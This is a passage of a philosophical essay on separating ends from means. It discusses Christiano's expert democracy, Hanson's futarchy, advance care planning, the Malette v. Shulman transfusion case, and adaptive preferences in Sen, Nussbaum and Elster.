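In the case of the minimum wage, parties first put together packages of aims. One party might want higher pay for the lowest earners and accept some lost jobs, while another puts jobs first. A third might hold that the state shouldn't interfere in private contracts. Voters choose between these packages, and their representatives bargain until some combination has a majority. Economists and policy analysts then work out whether a higher minimum wage would increase unemployment, by how much, and what else it would do. Legislators write the law, officials fill in the details, and voters can vote the government out if it hasn't advanced the aims they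 chose.

Christiano has citizens choose the aims partly because people come to understand their own values and interests through everyday life, which is not how anyone comes to understand labour markets. Aims also reflect people's particular interests much more than economic theories do, so a person has more to lose if others choose the aims without her. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) adds that a divided society has no publicly accepted standard of moral expertise. Even if someone rightly thinks her neighbour is wiser about justice, the state would publicly favour some people's interests over others' if it gave the neighbour extra votes.

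The plan fails if the specialists pursue aims of their own, or if legislators ignore the evidence. Christiano relies on four safeguards. The first is solidarity. An economist who shares her party's aims will try to advance them even when nobody can check her work. The second is overlapping understanding, a chain of people who each know part of what the next one knows. The economist explains her findings to a policy analyst, who explains them to legislators and journalists, who explain them to voters. Some of the content is lost along the way, but usually not all of it. The third is competition, which gives the other parties' economists a reason to look for her mistakes. The fourth is sanctions. An expert who makes a clear error can lose her reputation and her access to ministers, and politicians can lose the support of their party or their voters.

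These safeguards block policies that no substantial group of experts would defend, but they don't identify which of the remaining policies is best. When experts disagree, Christiano thinks a minister may act on any theory with substantial support among them, even if the minister can't say why it is better than its rivals. For example, Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón cited the popularity of the minimum wage as evidence that democracies ignore economics, and Christiano replies that economists themselves disagree about the policy.

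At first Christiano thought it was enough for the system to pursue the citizens' aims, whether or not they could tell that it was doing so. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him otherwise. He now holds that citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence that it is doing so, and that the same safeguards can provide those grounds, since a voter can notice that economists are warning about an economic model without understanding the model.

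### Hanson's futarchy

Hanson would replace more of the existing system. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he describes democracy as a way to combine people's values and also to combine their information. He thinks it combines information badly, and wants to change only that part. But he doesn't want to put experts in charge. In *Futarchy*, he warns that they might serve themselves, and would soon stop being the people who know most.

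In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposes that elected representatives define a numerical measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. Anyone could then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a policy would become law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare.

Suppose the legislature has defined a welfare score, W, that runs from 0 to 1, and someone proposes a higher minimum wage. Two markets open. In both, people trade an asset that will eventually pay W dollars. The first market cancels all its trades if the proposal fails, and the second cancels all its trades if the proposal passes. A trader in the first market therefore has to think only about futures in which the minimum wage goes up. If the price there settles at $0.62 and the price in the second market settles at $0.60, then

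E(W | higher minimum wage) = 0.62 and E(W | no change) = 0.60

where E stands for the traders' average expectation. If the gap is large enough and lasts long enough, the proposal becomes law. Traders in the second market get their money back. When officials later measure W and find that it is 0.65, anyone who bought at $0.62 in the first market makes three cents.

Speculative markets have a good record on simpler questions. Hanson reports that betting markets came closer than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on American presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. He also notes that nobody had directly compared speculative markets with academic institutions. Forecasts of elections and quarterly sales can be checked within months, whereas a measure of national welfare may have to cover decades. The two prices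 can also differ for reasons unrelated to the policy's effects. If traders expect the minimum wage to go up only when the economy is already strong, they will pay more in the first market even if they think the increase has no effect.

No national government has adopted futarchy. Hanson helped to design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have estimated trends in the Middle East depending on what the United States did, but its sponsors cancelled it in July 2003 after critics called it "terrorism futures". Organisations that run on blockchains have gone further. MetaDAO, which started in 2023, adopts a proposal if its token trades sufficiently higher in a market conditional on the proposal passing than in one conditional on it failing. In 2025 another, Optimism, ran a play-money contest to see how well forecasters could pick projects for grants, alongside the committee that normally picks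 them. These trials test the betting more than the voting, because people who hold the same token can usually agree that they want its price to rise, whereas a national legislature would first have to decide what goal to pursue.

### What happens to opinions when people learn more

Both proposals assume that many voters would support different policies if they knew more. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, tested this with ordinary surveys and randomised experiments. In one experiment, interviewers told some Americans, chosen at random, that crime had been falling, and these people were less keen to spend money on building prisons than those who weren't told. In another, people who were told how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid were less keen to cut aid than those who weren't. Gilens also found that tests of general political knowledge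 don't reliably show who is missing the relevant fact, since someone can know which party controls the Senate and still think that crime is rising.

Because people were assigned at random, the two groups had much the same values to begin with. Learning that crime has fallen gives people a reason to think new prisons would add less to safety, but no reason to care less about safety itself. The change is therefore most easily explained as a change in implementation preferences.

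The political scientist Scott Althaus used data from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies to estimate what a better-informed public would think. His statistical method compares people who are similar in characteristics such as income, education and sex but differ in political knowledge. If 40 percent of a group's poorly informed members favour a policy and 55 percent of its well-informed members do, the simulation puts support in the whole group at 55 percent. It estimates every other group's support in the same way and adds up the results. The simulated public was more progressive than the real one on some issues and more conservative on others.

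The simulation is weaker evidence about means than the experiments are. Two women with the same income and education may differ in how much they know about politics because they care about different things. If so, the simulation changes their values along with their information.

Larry Bartels found that better-informed people were much more likely to criticise the American tax cut of 2001, and inferred that ignorance accounted for its public support. But other political scientists reanalysed the same survey and found that support rose with information among Republicans and conservatives. More than 96 percent of the best-informed Republicans favoured the cut. More knowledge seems to have helped people on each side work out whether the cut suited their values, so a fully informed electorate might have been more divided about it.

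In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative group, bring its members together to read briefings, talk to each other and question experts, and then survey them again. In September 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues did this with 523 American voters over a long weekend in Texas, and also surveyed 844 people who stayed at home. Among the Republicans taking part, the share who wanted undocumented immigrants to have to leave the country before they could apply to live in it permanently fell from 79 percent to 40 percent. Democrats' support for some expensive spending plans also fell.

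Those are large changes in opinions about policy, but it is hard to say how much the participants' ends changed too. A Republican might have learned that forcing people to leave would cost more than she had thought. Or she might have spent the weekend with someone whose parents would have to go, and come to care more about what happened to them. Either would lower her support for the policy, so her answer to a question about the policy wouldn't show which had happened.

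### Means that people care about

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal argued in 1933 that economists can't take a goal from politicians and then choose the means on purely technical grounds. People also care about the means themselves and their side effects, so an expert who compares two policies only by how well they reach the stated goal treats everything else as if it didn't matter.

Nearly every voter wants less crime. A government could pursue that goal with longer prison sentences, more street lighting, a curfew or cameras on every corner. Even if all four prevented the same number of burglaries, most people would still prefer some to others. Similarly, a government can raise low incomes by requiring employers to pay more or by topping up wages out of taxes. Both policies could leave a cleaner with the same amount of money, but her employer and its customers would pay for the first,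 and taxpayers would pay for the second. She may also care whether the money comes as wages or as a benefit.

The American philosopher John Dewey raised a different objection in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He thought people can't settle on an end before considering the means, because finding out what an end requires is part of finding out whether it is worth having. He used Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork, in which villagers taste a pig that died in a house fire and go on burning down houses to get more. The villagers get the pork they want, so Dewey argued that their practice is absurd only when the pork is weighed against the houses they burn.

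One can reply, using the formula from decision theory, that the villagers valued their houses all along. Their utilities cover complete outcomes, such as "pork and no house", so learning that they would lose their houses changes what they choose but not what they want. This reply works if people already have a ranking of complete outcomes, but often they don't, as with the worker deciding how much to save. A voter who wants full-time workers to earn enough to live on may have no view about how many job losses she would accept to achieve that until somebody gives her a number.

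Suppose a higher minimum wage would give low-paid workers an extra $6 billion a year and eliminate 100,000 jobs. The law is worth having if and only if saving one job matters less than $60,000 a year in extra pay for others. If voters have asked only for "better pay without too many job losses", an analyst who recommends for or against the law has to decide how much extra pay would justify losing a job, and so decides part of the goal herself, perhaps without noticing.

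### Do the safeguards answer this?

Christiano anticipates much of the problem. He says the aims must be reasonably determinate, citizens must decide the trade-offs, and the aims can include limits on the state. A voter who hates cameras on street corners can therefore support a party that promises not to install them, which answers part of Myrdal's objection.

In practice, however, she can't specify much. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, points out that citizens in this system are mostly consumers who pick from packages others have prepared. The party closest to her on cameras may be furthest from her on the minimum wage, and no party is likely to say how many dollars it thinks a job is worth. Ivanković also worries about framing, which leads people to choose differently depending on how the same options are described. Voters may accept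 a law when told that 95 percent of low-paid workers will keep their jobs, but reject it when told that 5 percent will lose them. Christiano answers that open argument between rivals makes such manipulation harder, but grants that the subject needs much more work.

The four safeguards don't fill the gap either. They are good at exposing an economist who gets the number of lost jobs badly wrong, but if she gets it right and then quietly values each job at $40,000, she has made no error that a colleague could correct. Solidarity helps a little, because she probably shares her party's general outlook, but people who share one can still disagree about whether the figure should be $40,000 or $80,000.

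Hanson's design does better in one respect, because W can't be calculated until somebody has written down the weights. But a choice of weights can look like a technical detail. One measure Hanson suggests is the sum of the square roots of the groups' shares of GDP. Suppose one group has 100 and another has 25, so the score is 10 + 5 = 15. If a policy changed this to 81 and 36, the country would be 8 units poorer but less unequal, and the score would still be 9 + 6 = 15. With logarithms instead of square roots, the policy would count as an improvement, and with a plain sum it would count as a loss. Most voters have a view about inequality but very few have one about square roots, so whoever drafts the formula chooses for them unless someone explains to the legislature who gains and who loses under each alternative.

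Myrdal's objection is harder for Hanson to answer. He can reply that representatives could add whatever people care about to the measure, including leisure, the environment and happiness. If people dislike surveillance for its own sake, the measure can fall with every new camera. But Hanson worries that representatives might also write their favourite policies into the measure, for example by giving it a large bonus if a certain road gets built. He suggests that courts could strike out such terms, or that the public could treat them as scandalous. A court would then have to decide whether a penalty for cameras expresses a value or favours a policy, and for someone who objects to the cameras themselves it does both. Hanson adds that, at worst, representatives would choose policies much as they do now. He is right, but this means that futarchy separates ends from means only where people have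 no preferences about the means themselves.

Hanson has a more ingenious answer to Dewey's point, though he offers it as a way to deal with "bugs" in the definition of welfare. A second market would estimate how a policy will score on the definition the legislature will use a year from now. If traders expect representatives to be horrified by the results and change the definition, they can bet on that, and the second market can veto the policy. This could stop the villagers from burning down the first house, as long as someone foresees the regret. But these traders are betting on what voters and their representatives will value, so the market no longer estimates only facts. The veto also gives future ends priority over present ones, although a year of experience can mislead people as well as teach them.

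A simpler remedy is to send the decision back. Specialists could report that one version of the law gives workers $6 billion and eliminates 100,000 jobs, while a weaker version gives them $3 billion and eliminates 20,000. Elected representatives or a group of ordinary citizens could then choose between them. British Columbia used a citizens' assembly to recommend a new electoral system, and according to Jane Mansbridge and colleagues, in the same volume as Christiano, 58 percent of voters supported its proposal in a referendum. A similar proposal got 37 percent in Ontario, after newspapers had spent less time explaining the assembly's work.

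This remedy creates a difficulty for both theories. An electoral system is largely a means, and the assembly members had to learn a lot before they could recommend one. The more precisely citizens state their aims, the closer they come to choosing the policy, and the more they need to know. If they state their aims loosely, they don't need to know economics, but specialists make more of the value judgments.

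### Are political disputes mostly about facts?

This problem would matter less if most political disagreement were about facts, because voters would then largely agree on the trade-offs that specialists had to make. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that disinterested citizens who disagree about economic policy do so mostly because they predict different consequences. In one of his examples, the minimum wage, both sides want everyone to earn a living wage but disagree about whether the law would help. Hanson similarly claims that specialists in monetary policy sometimes differ over how much inflation matters compared with unemployment, but argue mostly about how to control them.

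People also disagree about some facts less than they appear to. In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues offered Americans small payments for answering factual questions about politics correctly, or for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Many people had apparently been expressing support for their party rather than reporting a firm belief. This is encouraging for Hanson, since a betting market also pays people to be accurate.

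On the other side, Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American universities in the 1990s. They asked for numerical estimates of how the economy works, opinions on particular policies, and values, such as the importance of equality. The economists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates. Friedman's claim about ordinary citizens could still be right, since they may differ much more about the facts than economists do. But Christiano's and Hanson's proposals both rely on knowledgeable people, and this survey suggests that such people still disagree about policy largely because they want different things.

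Some disputes hardly depend on the facts. Christiano discusses research that destroys fertilised eggs to obtain stem cells. Opponents believe that a fertilised egg is a person and that the research kills it. Supporters disagree, and think that stopping the research abandons people it could help. Both sides can know exactly what happens in the laboratory, and a betting market could not settle which of them is right.

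Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of voters' disagreement is about facts, and any such figure would depend on how the researcher described people's ends. Almost everyone favours prosperity and safety, so if those are the ends, nearly every argument is about means. Disagreement about values appears when people have to say how much of one thing they would give up for another. If every economist agreed that a higher minimum wage would bring $6 billion in extra pay and eliminate 100,000 jobs, a voter who valued each job at $40,000 would still support it and one who valued each job at $80,000 would still oppose it, without either being mistaken about the economy.

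## Patients' goals and their treatment choices

Doctors usually know more about what a treatment will do, while patients know more about what they want from it. Medicine therefore seems well suited to the division of labour that Christiano proposed for politics, with patients choosing the goals and doctors choosing most of the means. End-of-life planning has moved some way in this direction. But the law also allows a competent adult to refuse a treatment that would achieve exactly what she wants, so patients have a strong claim over means as well.

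### From lists of treatments to conversations about goals

Many patients can't take part in the most serious decisions about their care. The National Academies' *Clinician-Patient Communication and Advance Care Planning* describes an American study of people who died at 60 or older and faced treatment decisions in their final days. By then, 70 percent of them were incapable of taking part.

An advance directive lets a person state her wishes while she still can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) traces its legal basis in the United States to court cases that helped secure the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. A 1990 federal law then gave patients the right to be told that they could put their treatment preferences in writing. A traditional directive lists treatments, such as ventilators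 and feeding tubes, for the person to accept or refuse. These are implementation preferences, and she records them before anyone knows what illness she will have or what the treatment could do for it.

Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, argue that people shouldn't be asked to choose treatments in advance. Patients often expect that they couldn't cope with a disability and say they would refuse aggressive treatment if disabled, but many accept such treatment once they have become disabled and adapted. Advance instructions may also not suit unforeseen events. For example, a woman with lung cancer may refuse a ventilator because she doesn't want to die slowly on one, and then have an attack of heart failure that a short time on a ventilator would get her through. Directives may also cover only the most dramatic technology, whereas relatives often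 have to decide whether a parent with dementia should go back to hospital for another course of antibiotics.

Sudore and Fried would rather prepare patients and their families to make decisions as they arise. The patient chooses someone to speak for her, talks over time about the outcomes she hopes for and fears, and says how far that person may depart from her wishes. A doctor might ask whether she considers any condition worse than death, or whether she would want every possible treatment if she could no longer recognise her family.

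They concede that broad values such as "dignity" and "freedom from pain" are too general to settle most treatment decisions, since a family could cite dignity for or against another operation. A useful goal has to be more specific. For example, a patient might say she would spend weeks in hospital for a fair chance of living at home afterwards.

Many patients seem to like this approach. *Micromanaging Death* (Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues, 2005) reports interviews with 337 outpatients aged 65 or over and the people they had chosen to decide for them. Very few wanted to record specific treatment choices and have doctors follow them without exception. Among the patients who wanted a directive, half preferred one with only general values and goals. Professional opinion has moved the same way. *How International Experts Define Advance Care Planning* (van der Steen, de Wit and colleagues, 2024)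 describes a shift towards conversations about values and preferences in a broad sense. The American Medical Association's *Advance Care Planning* (2022) still encourages people to express both the values they want to govern their care and any preferences about particular interventions.

### What seriously ill patients would accept

The case for asking about outcomes rests partly on a study by Fried and colleagues (2002), *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*. They questioned 226 people aged 60 or over whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or lung disease. They described various treatments and their results, and specified that anyone who refused treatment would die of the underlying illness.

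Almost everyone (223 people, or 98.7 percent) would accept a low-burden treatment that restored their current health. Only 25 of them would refuse if the burden was high, with a longer hospital stay, more tests and more invasive procedures. But 166 would refuse if they would survive with severe functional impairment, and 198 would refuse if they would survive with cognitive impairment. When the outcome was uncertain, fewer people accepted treatment as the chance of a bad outcome rose, and the risk of impairment deterred them more than the risk of death.

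The formula from decision theory accounts for this pattern. Suppose Walter gives death a value of 0, a return to his current health 100, and survival with severe cognitive impairment −50. A treatment has a probability p of restoring his health and otherwise leaves him impaired. If the burden of the treatment costs him b, its value is

100p − 50(1 − p) − b = 150p − 50 − b

Walter should accept a short course of drugs, with a burden of 5, if p is above about 0.37. He should accept weeks in intensive care, with a burden of 40, only if p is above 0.6. At even odds he would take the drugs and refuse intensive care. If the risk were death instead of impairment, the value would be 100p − b, and he would accept intensive care at any p above 0.4. Walter can't say whether he wants intensive care without knowing what it is likely to achieve. A doctor who knows how Walter values the outcomes and the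 burden can work out whether he would want a treatment, even one Walter has never heard of.

Other studies also found that outcomes matter a great deal. The 2026 review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes research in which most seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube to live, or needing constant care from others, as no better than death. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 5,373 older Americans and found that 69 percent would reject all life-prolonging treatment if severely disabled or in severe pain.

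Still, the 25 people who turned down a return to their current health because of the burden were not treating medicine purely as a means. Weeks of tests and tubes are part of a patient's life, and she can dislike them in themselves, just as the woman with the headache enjoyed her tea for its own sake. Fried and colleagues also varied treatments mainly by how burdensome they were, so we can't learn much from their results about people who object to one particular treatment however easy and effective it is.

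### What relatives know, and what patients let them decide

Under the usual legal standard, relatives of a patient who can't speak for herself should choose as she would have. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which relatives or chosen representatives tried to predict what treatment patients had said they would want in hypothetical situations. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the predictions were right 68 percent of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Representatives the patients had picked did no better, and neither did those who had already discussed treatment preferences with the patient.

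This is less surprising if treatment choices depend on several things. Walter's wife may know that he dreads dementia, but to predict his answer she also has to know how much risk of it he would accept, how much he minds hospitals, and what odds he had in mind when he answered. Planning seems to help more with broad goals. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, a 2024 trial with 426 pairs of patients and representatives, found that pairs who went through a planning programme agreed about end-of-life goals more often than pairs who received usual care. However, it's easier to agree on one of a few broad goals than to predict answers to a long series of medical scenarios, so the two results don't prove that relatives understand ends better than means.

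Patients often don't want their representatives to follow instructions exactly. In the study by Hawkins and colleagues, a substantial proportion of patients would give their representative a lot of leeway or complete leeway, and only 9 percent would give none. On average, patients wanted to give their representatives more leeway than the representatives thought they should have. These patients were apparently willing to let someone else choose the means if that person kept to their goals. But patients differed a great deal, and their representatives often misunderstood how they wanted decisions made, so a doctor can't assume that a patient who hasn't said who should choose her treatment has handed over that choice.

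### Do goals last longer than treatment choices?

Reviews of the research don't show that patients' goals are steadier than their treatment choices, even though a treatment choice can change whenever the medical facts do.

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found that more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, and that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than acceptances. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, more than half of the patients changed their minds at least once. The reviewers found no difference in how often people changed their goals and their treatment preferences, and concluded that neither is inherently more stable.

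Part of the contrast with the earlier review comes from how often researchers asked patients. If a patient has a 10 percent chance of changing her answer each time she is asked again, asking her twice will reveal a change 10 percent of the time, while asking her seven times will reveal at least one change about 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Murali and colleagues found more instability in studies with more assessments. They also cite a study outside their review in which terminally ill patients rated their will to live every 12 hours, and the ratings rose and fell with their health and mood.

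The comparison between goals and treatments is also weaker than it sounds. Only one of the 25 studies measured both in the same patients. More importantly, the "goals of care" in this research are choices such as whether to extend life or live comfortably, which depend partly on what is possible. Suppose a woman with heart failure wants more time with her grandchildren and doesn't want to suffer. In March, when aggressive treatment offers a good chance of another year at home, she chooses longer life. By September the chance is tiny, and she chooses comfort. The researchers would record a changed goal, although she values time and comfort as much as before.

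Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In three of the studies Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences, and in one of these they moved towards aggressive care. But hopelessness and depression were also associated with changes, and they may alter what a person cares about as well as what she expects.

Researchers have done little to test how stable people's deeper values are. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found 48 measurements of preferences across 39 studies of older people. Of these measurements, 26 concerned treatments, while only four concerned general goals for care and five the balance between quality and length of life. People's deepest values may hardly change even when their stated goals do. But nobody can yet defend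 giving a patient's goals more authority on the grounds that they last longer than treatment choices.

### Does planning around goals change the care?

Emanuel and Scandrett (2010) wrote in *Decisions at the end of life* that the match between a patient's goals and her care should be the "gold standard" of palliative care. Recent trials have had more success in getting people to discuss and record their goals than in showing that they receive care that matches those goals.

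*Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, published in 2025, describes a randomised trial of 141 patients with advanced illnesses, some of whom discussed their care goals with nurses. Those who had the discussion did not report significantly more engagement in planning, but their doctors later recorded more conversations about serious illness. *Palliative care interventions and outcomes in patients with heart failure*, a 2026 survey of earlier reviews, includes one that found low-quality evidence that planning programmes raised the number of patients with documented planning from an assumed 489 per thousand to 822. Another review found no significant benefit.

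A few trials measured whether people agreed on a goal. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* describes one in which a decision aid had no effect after three months on whether families and clinicians agreed on the main goal for nursing home residents with dementia, but had increased agreement by nine months or the resident's death. That is encouraging, but a family and a doctor can agree on comfort and still send the resident to hospital. Another 2026 review, *Goals of Care Discussions in Medical Training*, links conversations about goals with more hospice use and less intensive treatment. Patients who already prefer comfort may be more willing to have these conversations, so the link doesn't establish that the conversations changed their care.

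Existing records are often a poor guide to what patients want. The 2026 review of very old patients cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2 percent of the time. Murali and colleagues doubt that better documents would solve the problem. They think planning should prepare people to make decisions when the time comes, which is close to what Sudore and Fried proposed 15 years earlier.

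The gold standard, care that matches the patient's goals, is hard to measure. If a patient asked for longer life in April and comfort in June, care that follows her April record will no longer match her goal in June. And if her only recorded goal is dignity, almost any decent care will match it.

### The card in Georgette Malette's purse

On 30 June 1979, Georgette Malette, aged 57, was a passenger in a car that collided head-on with a truck in Ontario. The crash killed her husband, and an ambulance brought her unconscious to the hospital in Kirkland Lake. David Shulman, a family doctor on duty in the emergency department, found that she was bleeding heavily and going into shock.

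According to the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a nurse then found a card in Malette's purse, printed in French and signed but not dated or witnessed. On it Malette declared that as one of Jehovah's Witnesses she wanted no blood under any circumstances, that she fully understood what this implied, and that she was determined to obey the Bible's command to abstain from blood. She had no religious objection to alternatives such as saline. Shulman knew about the card, but when her condition worsened he gave her transfusions himself. About three hours later Malette's daughter arrived with a church elder and demanded that he stop, but he refused.

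Shulman thought he had a professional duty to save his patient. He also doubted that the card still expressed her wishes. She might have left the faith, signed under pressure from her family or without knowing the risks, or changed her mind had she been awake to hear that she was dying. Malette recovered very well and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and in good faith and may well have saved her life, but held that the transfusions were a battery and awarded her $20,000. He dismissed her claims against the hospital and its staff.

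The appeal judges unanimously upheld the award. They reasoned that a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency because a reasonable person would want the help. Malette's card removed the basis for that assumption. If she had been conscious and refused blood, Shulman would have had to obey her, and he was equally bound by instructions she had given in advance.

Shulman's lawyer argued that a refusal should bind a doctor only if the patient has heard about the risks in her particular situation. The court didn't decide whether the law ever requires an "informed refusal". It held that her instructions still applied even though Shulman had no chance to advise her, because she had written them for exactly such a situation. His doubts would have mattered if he'd had evidence for them, but he had none, and by carrying the card she showed that she still meant what it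 said. The court also found that her right to refuse outweighed the state's interests in preserving life and protecting the integrity of the medical profession.

### An end, or a limit on the means?

A plan that recorded only Malette's goals might have led to the same transfusions. Nothing suggested that she wished to die, and the card listed treatments that could help keep her alive. If asked what outcome she hoped for after an accident, she might well have said recovery, and a doctor would have inferred that she should be given blood.

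Someone who refuses blood out of obedience to God is expressing a preference about ends, although her refusal looks like a choice of means because blood is one way to survive an injury. She wants to obey, and better odds of survival don't change that. In the formula, she removes transfusion from the list of actions before comparing the values of the rest. If doctors discover that blood would save her with a probability of 0.95 rather than 0.8, the ranking of the remaining actions stays the same.

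The court also explained her refusal by the Jehovah's Witness belief that accepting blood would forfeit the chance of resurrection and eternal salvation. On this account, her refusal is partly an implementation preference, because it rests on a belief about the consequences of accepting blood. It still differs from Norma's choice of the yellow box, because no doctor can check whether the belief is true. Medical training gives the doctor no advantage on this question, and the court said it was not for him to judge her religious principles.

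Some objections to blood are much easier to check. *Why Many Are Refusing Blood*, an article from the Witnesses' publisher, Watchtower, reports that tainted blood and blood products infected about 1,200 Canadians with HIV and another 12,000 with hepatitis C during the 1980s. A man who refuses a transfusion only because he fears infection would presumably accept blood he knew to be safe, but Malette's card made no exception for safe blood.

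Sudore and Fried allow for refusals like hers, accepting that a patient with consistent, long-held beliefs may reasonably specify treatments in advance. They suggest asking patients whether there are any decisions they would never want a relative to change, and anyone who plans care around goals should ask this.

### The right to choose the wrong means

Suppose that the man who fears infection is awake, competent and bleeding. He badly wants to live, but he refuses donated blood because he overestimates its risk. This is an ordinary mistake about means, and a doctor can show him the figures. If he still refuses, the principle in *Malette* protects him too. The Ontario Court of Appeal said that patients must be free to make choices that others consider unwise or foolish, and held that a doctor could not ignore a patient's refusal even if she was unwilling to discuss the doctor's advice. The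 state may sometimes require medical procedures to remove a threat to public health, but not solely for the patient's own good.

The court reasoned mainly that people have a right to control their own bodies. The law of battery protects people from unwanted touching, and Shulman was liable although his treatment did Malette no physical harm and may have saved her life. This reasoning supports a right to decide what is done to one's body, which is narrower than a general right to choose one's own means. An employer who enrols a worker in the wrong pension plan, for example, may frustrate her wishes but doesn't interfere with her body.

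The risk of abuse is another reason to make treatment choices hard to override as a general rule, even though some overrides would do good. The court said that a patient's right to decide would mean nothing if her choice had to give way to a doctor's conscientious judgment. A rule that let doctors override only mistaken choices about means would give them nearly the same power, since a doctor who disagrees with a patient can usually describe her choice as a poor way to stay healthy, as Shulman could have done with the card.

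Doctors can also be wrong about what the patient wants. Shulman had never met Malette, and even close relatives wrongly predict about a third of treatment choices. This risk of error mainly affects how much a patient's refusal should count as evidence of what would be good for her. It is a weaker reason to defer to her when she has made her goals plain and is clearly wrong about a medical fact. If it were the only reason to defer, a doctor would sometimes be justified in giving blood to the man who fears infection, even though he refuses it.

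That man, like the woman who trusted tea, can be plainly wrong about what works and still keep the right to decide. His right is as strong as Malette's because it doesn't depend on whether he is refusing for the sake of an end or choosing a poor means to one. When a patient has left no instructions, the doctor has to rely on what a reasonable person would want. Without the card in Malette's purse, the same transfusions would have been lawful.

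## Deprived people who report contentment

The Ontario court treated the card in Georgette Malette's purse as a statement of what she wanted because there was no evidence that she had signed it under pressure. Many poor people live under constant pressure and have few alternatives. A woman who wants little because little was ever available to her may be wrong about what to want as well as how to get it. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when someone forms it by adjusting to limited options. Adaptive preferences are the best-known examples of ends that may be mistaken.

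In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen doesn't think this satisfaction is enough to show that the person is doing well. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he explains why adapting to deprivation can make sense. Someone who sees no prospect of change can avoid disappointment by enjoying small mercies and "cutting desires to shape".

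Governments that base decisions on people's satisfaction can therefore choose badly. Suppose a district council can afford one well. In one village, women walk two hours for water and 5 percent of them complain. In another, the pump breaks down every month and 60 percent complain. A council that counts complaints will build the well in the village that already has a pump.

### The widows and widowers of 1944

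Sen's most famous evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. The source appears to be Lal and Seal's survey of the Singur area, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports that 45.6 percent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", meaning middling, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Sen gives the same figure for widows but 48.5 percent for widowers. In his version, 45.6 percent of widowers and no widows answered "indifferent".

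Widows were among the most neglected people in rural Bengal, so Sen took their answers as a sign that they had got used to poor health. But the answers alone don't show that the widows were sicker than the widowers. Men could remarry much more easily than women, so the men who were still widowers may have been unusually old or ill. The count of exactly zero may also reflect who answered for the widows, or how the interviewers recorded what they heard. Sixty years later, in India's National Sample Survey of 2004, older widows reported about 13 percent more illness than older widowers, so by then widows were evidently willing to say they were ill.

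Sen's broader claim doesn't depend on this survey. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care, yet in the 1980s India had only about 93 women for every 100 men. Sen calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's, so many Indian women were dying of neglect, whatever they said about their lives.

Even if the 1944 figures are right, they are weak evidence that people have mistaken ends. A widow who is ill but calls her health good has a false belief about her health, or is comparing herself with people who are worse off. She may want to be healthy as much as any widower does.

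### Jayamma at the brick kiln

Nussbaum's example of Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in the Indian state of Kerala, comes closer to a mistaken end. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children with her wages, and she also did all the housework. She didn't protest, and according to Nussbaum she didn't even seem to think that anyone was wronging her, because she saw this as how things were and would be. Vasanti, another woman Nussbaum describes, did sense that what was happening to her was wrong.

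Nothing here suggests that Jayamma wanted low pay for its own sake or would have turned down a rise. If she had a mistaken end, it was probably less visible, such as caring about her family's comfort and hardly at all about her own.

An attitude like that can help cause the deprivation. In Sen's account of the household, family members cooperate to produce what they have but conflict over how to divide it. A woman who thinks only of the family's welfare won't press for her own share, so she tends to get less. Sen adds that great inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". Jayamma's acceptance of her husband's spending may therefore be one reason he could continue it.

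### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how such preferences form in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox in the fable has a false belief, which tasting a grape would correct. Elster was more interested in a fox that stops wanting the grapes. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, so the desire fades without the fox deciding to give it up or noticing why. The desire might well return if the grapes came within reach.

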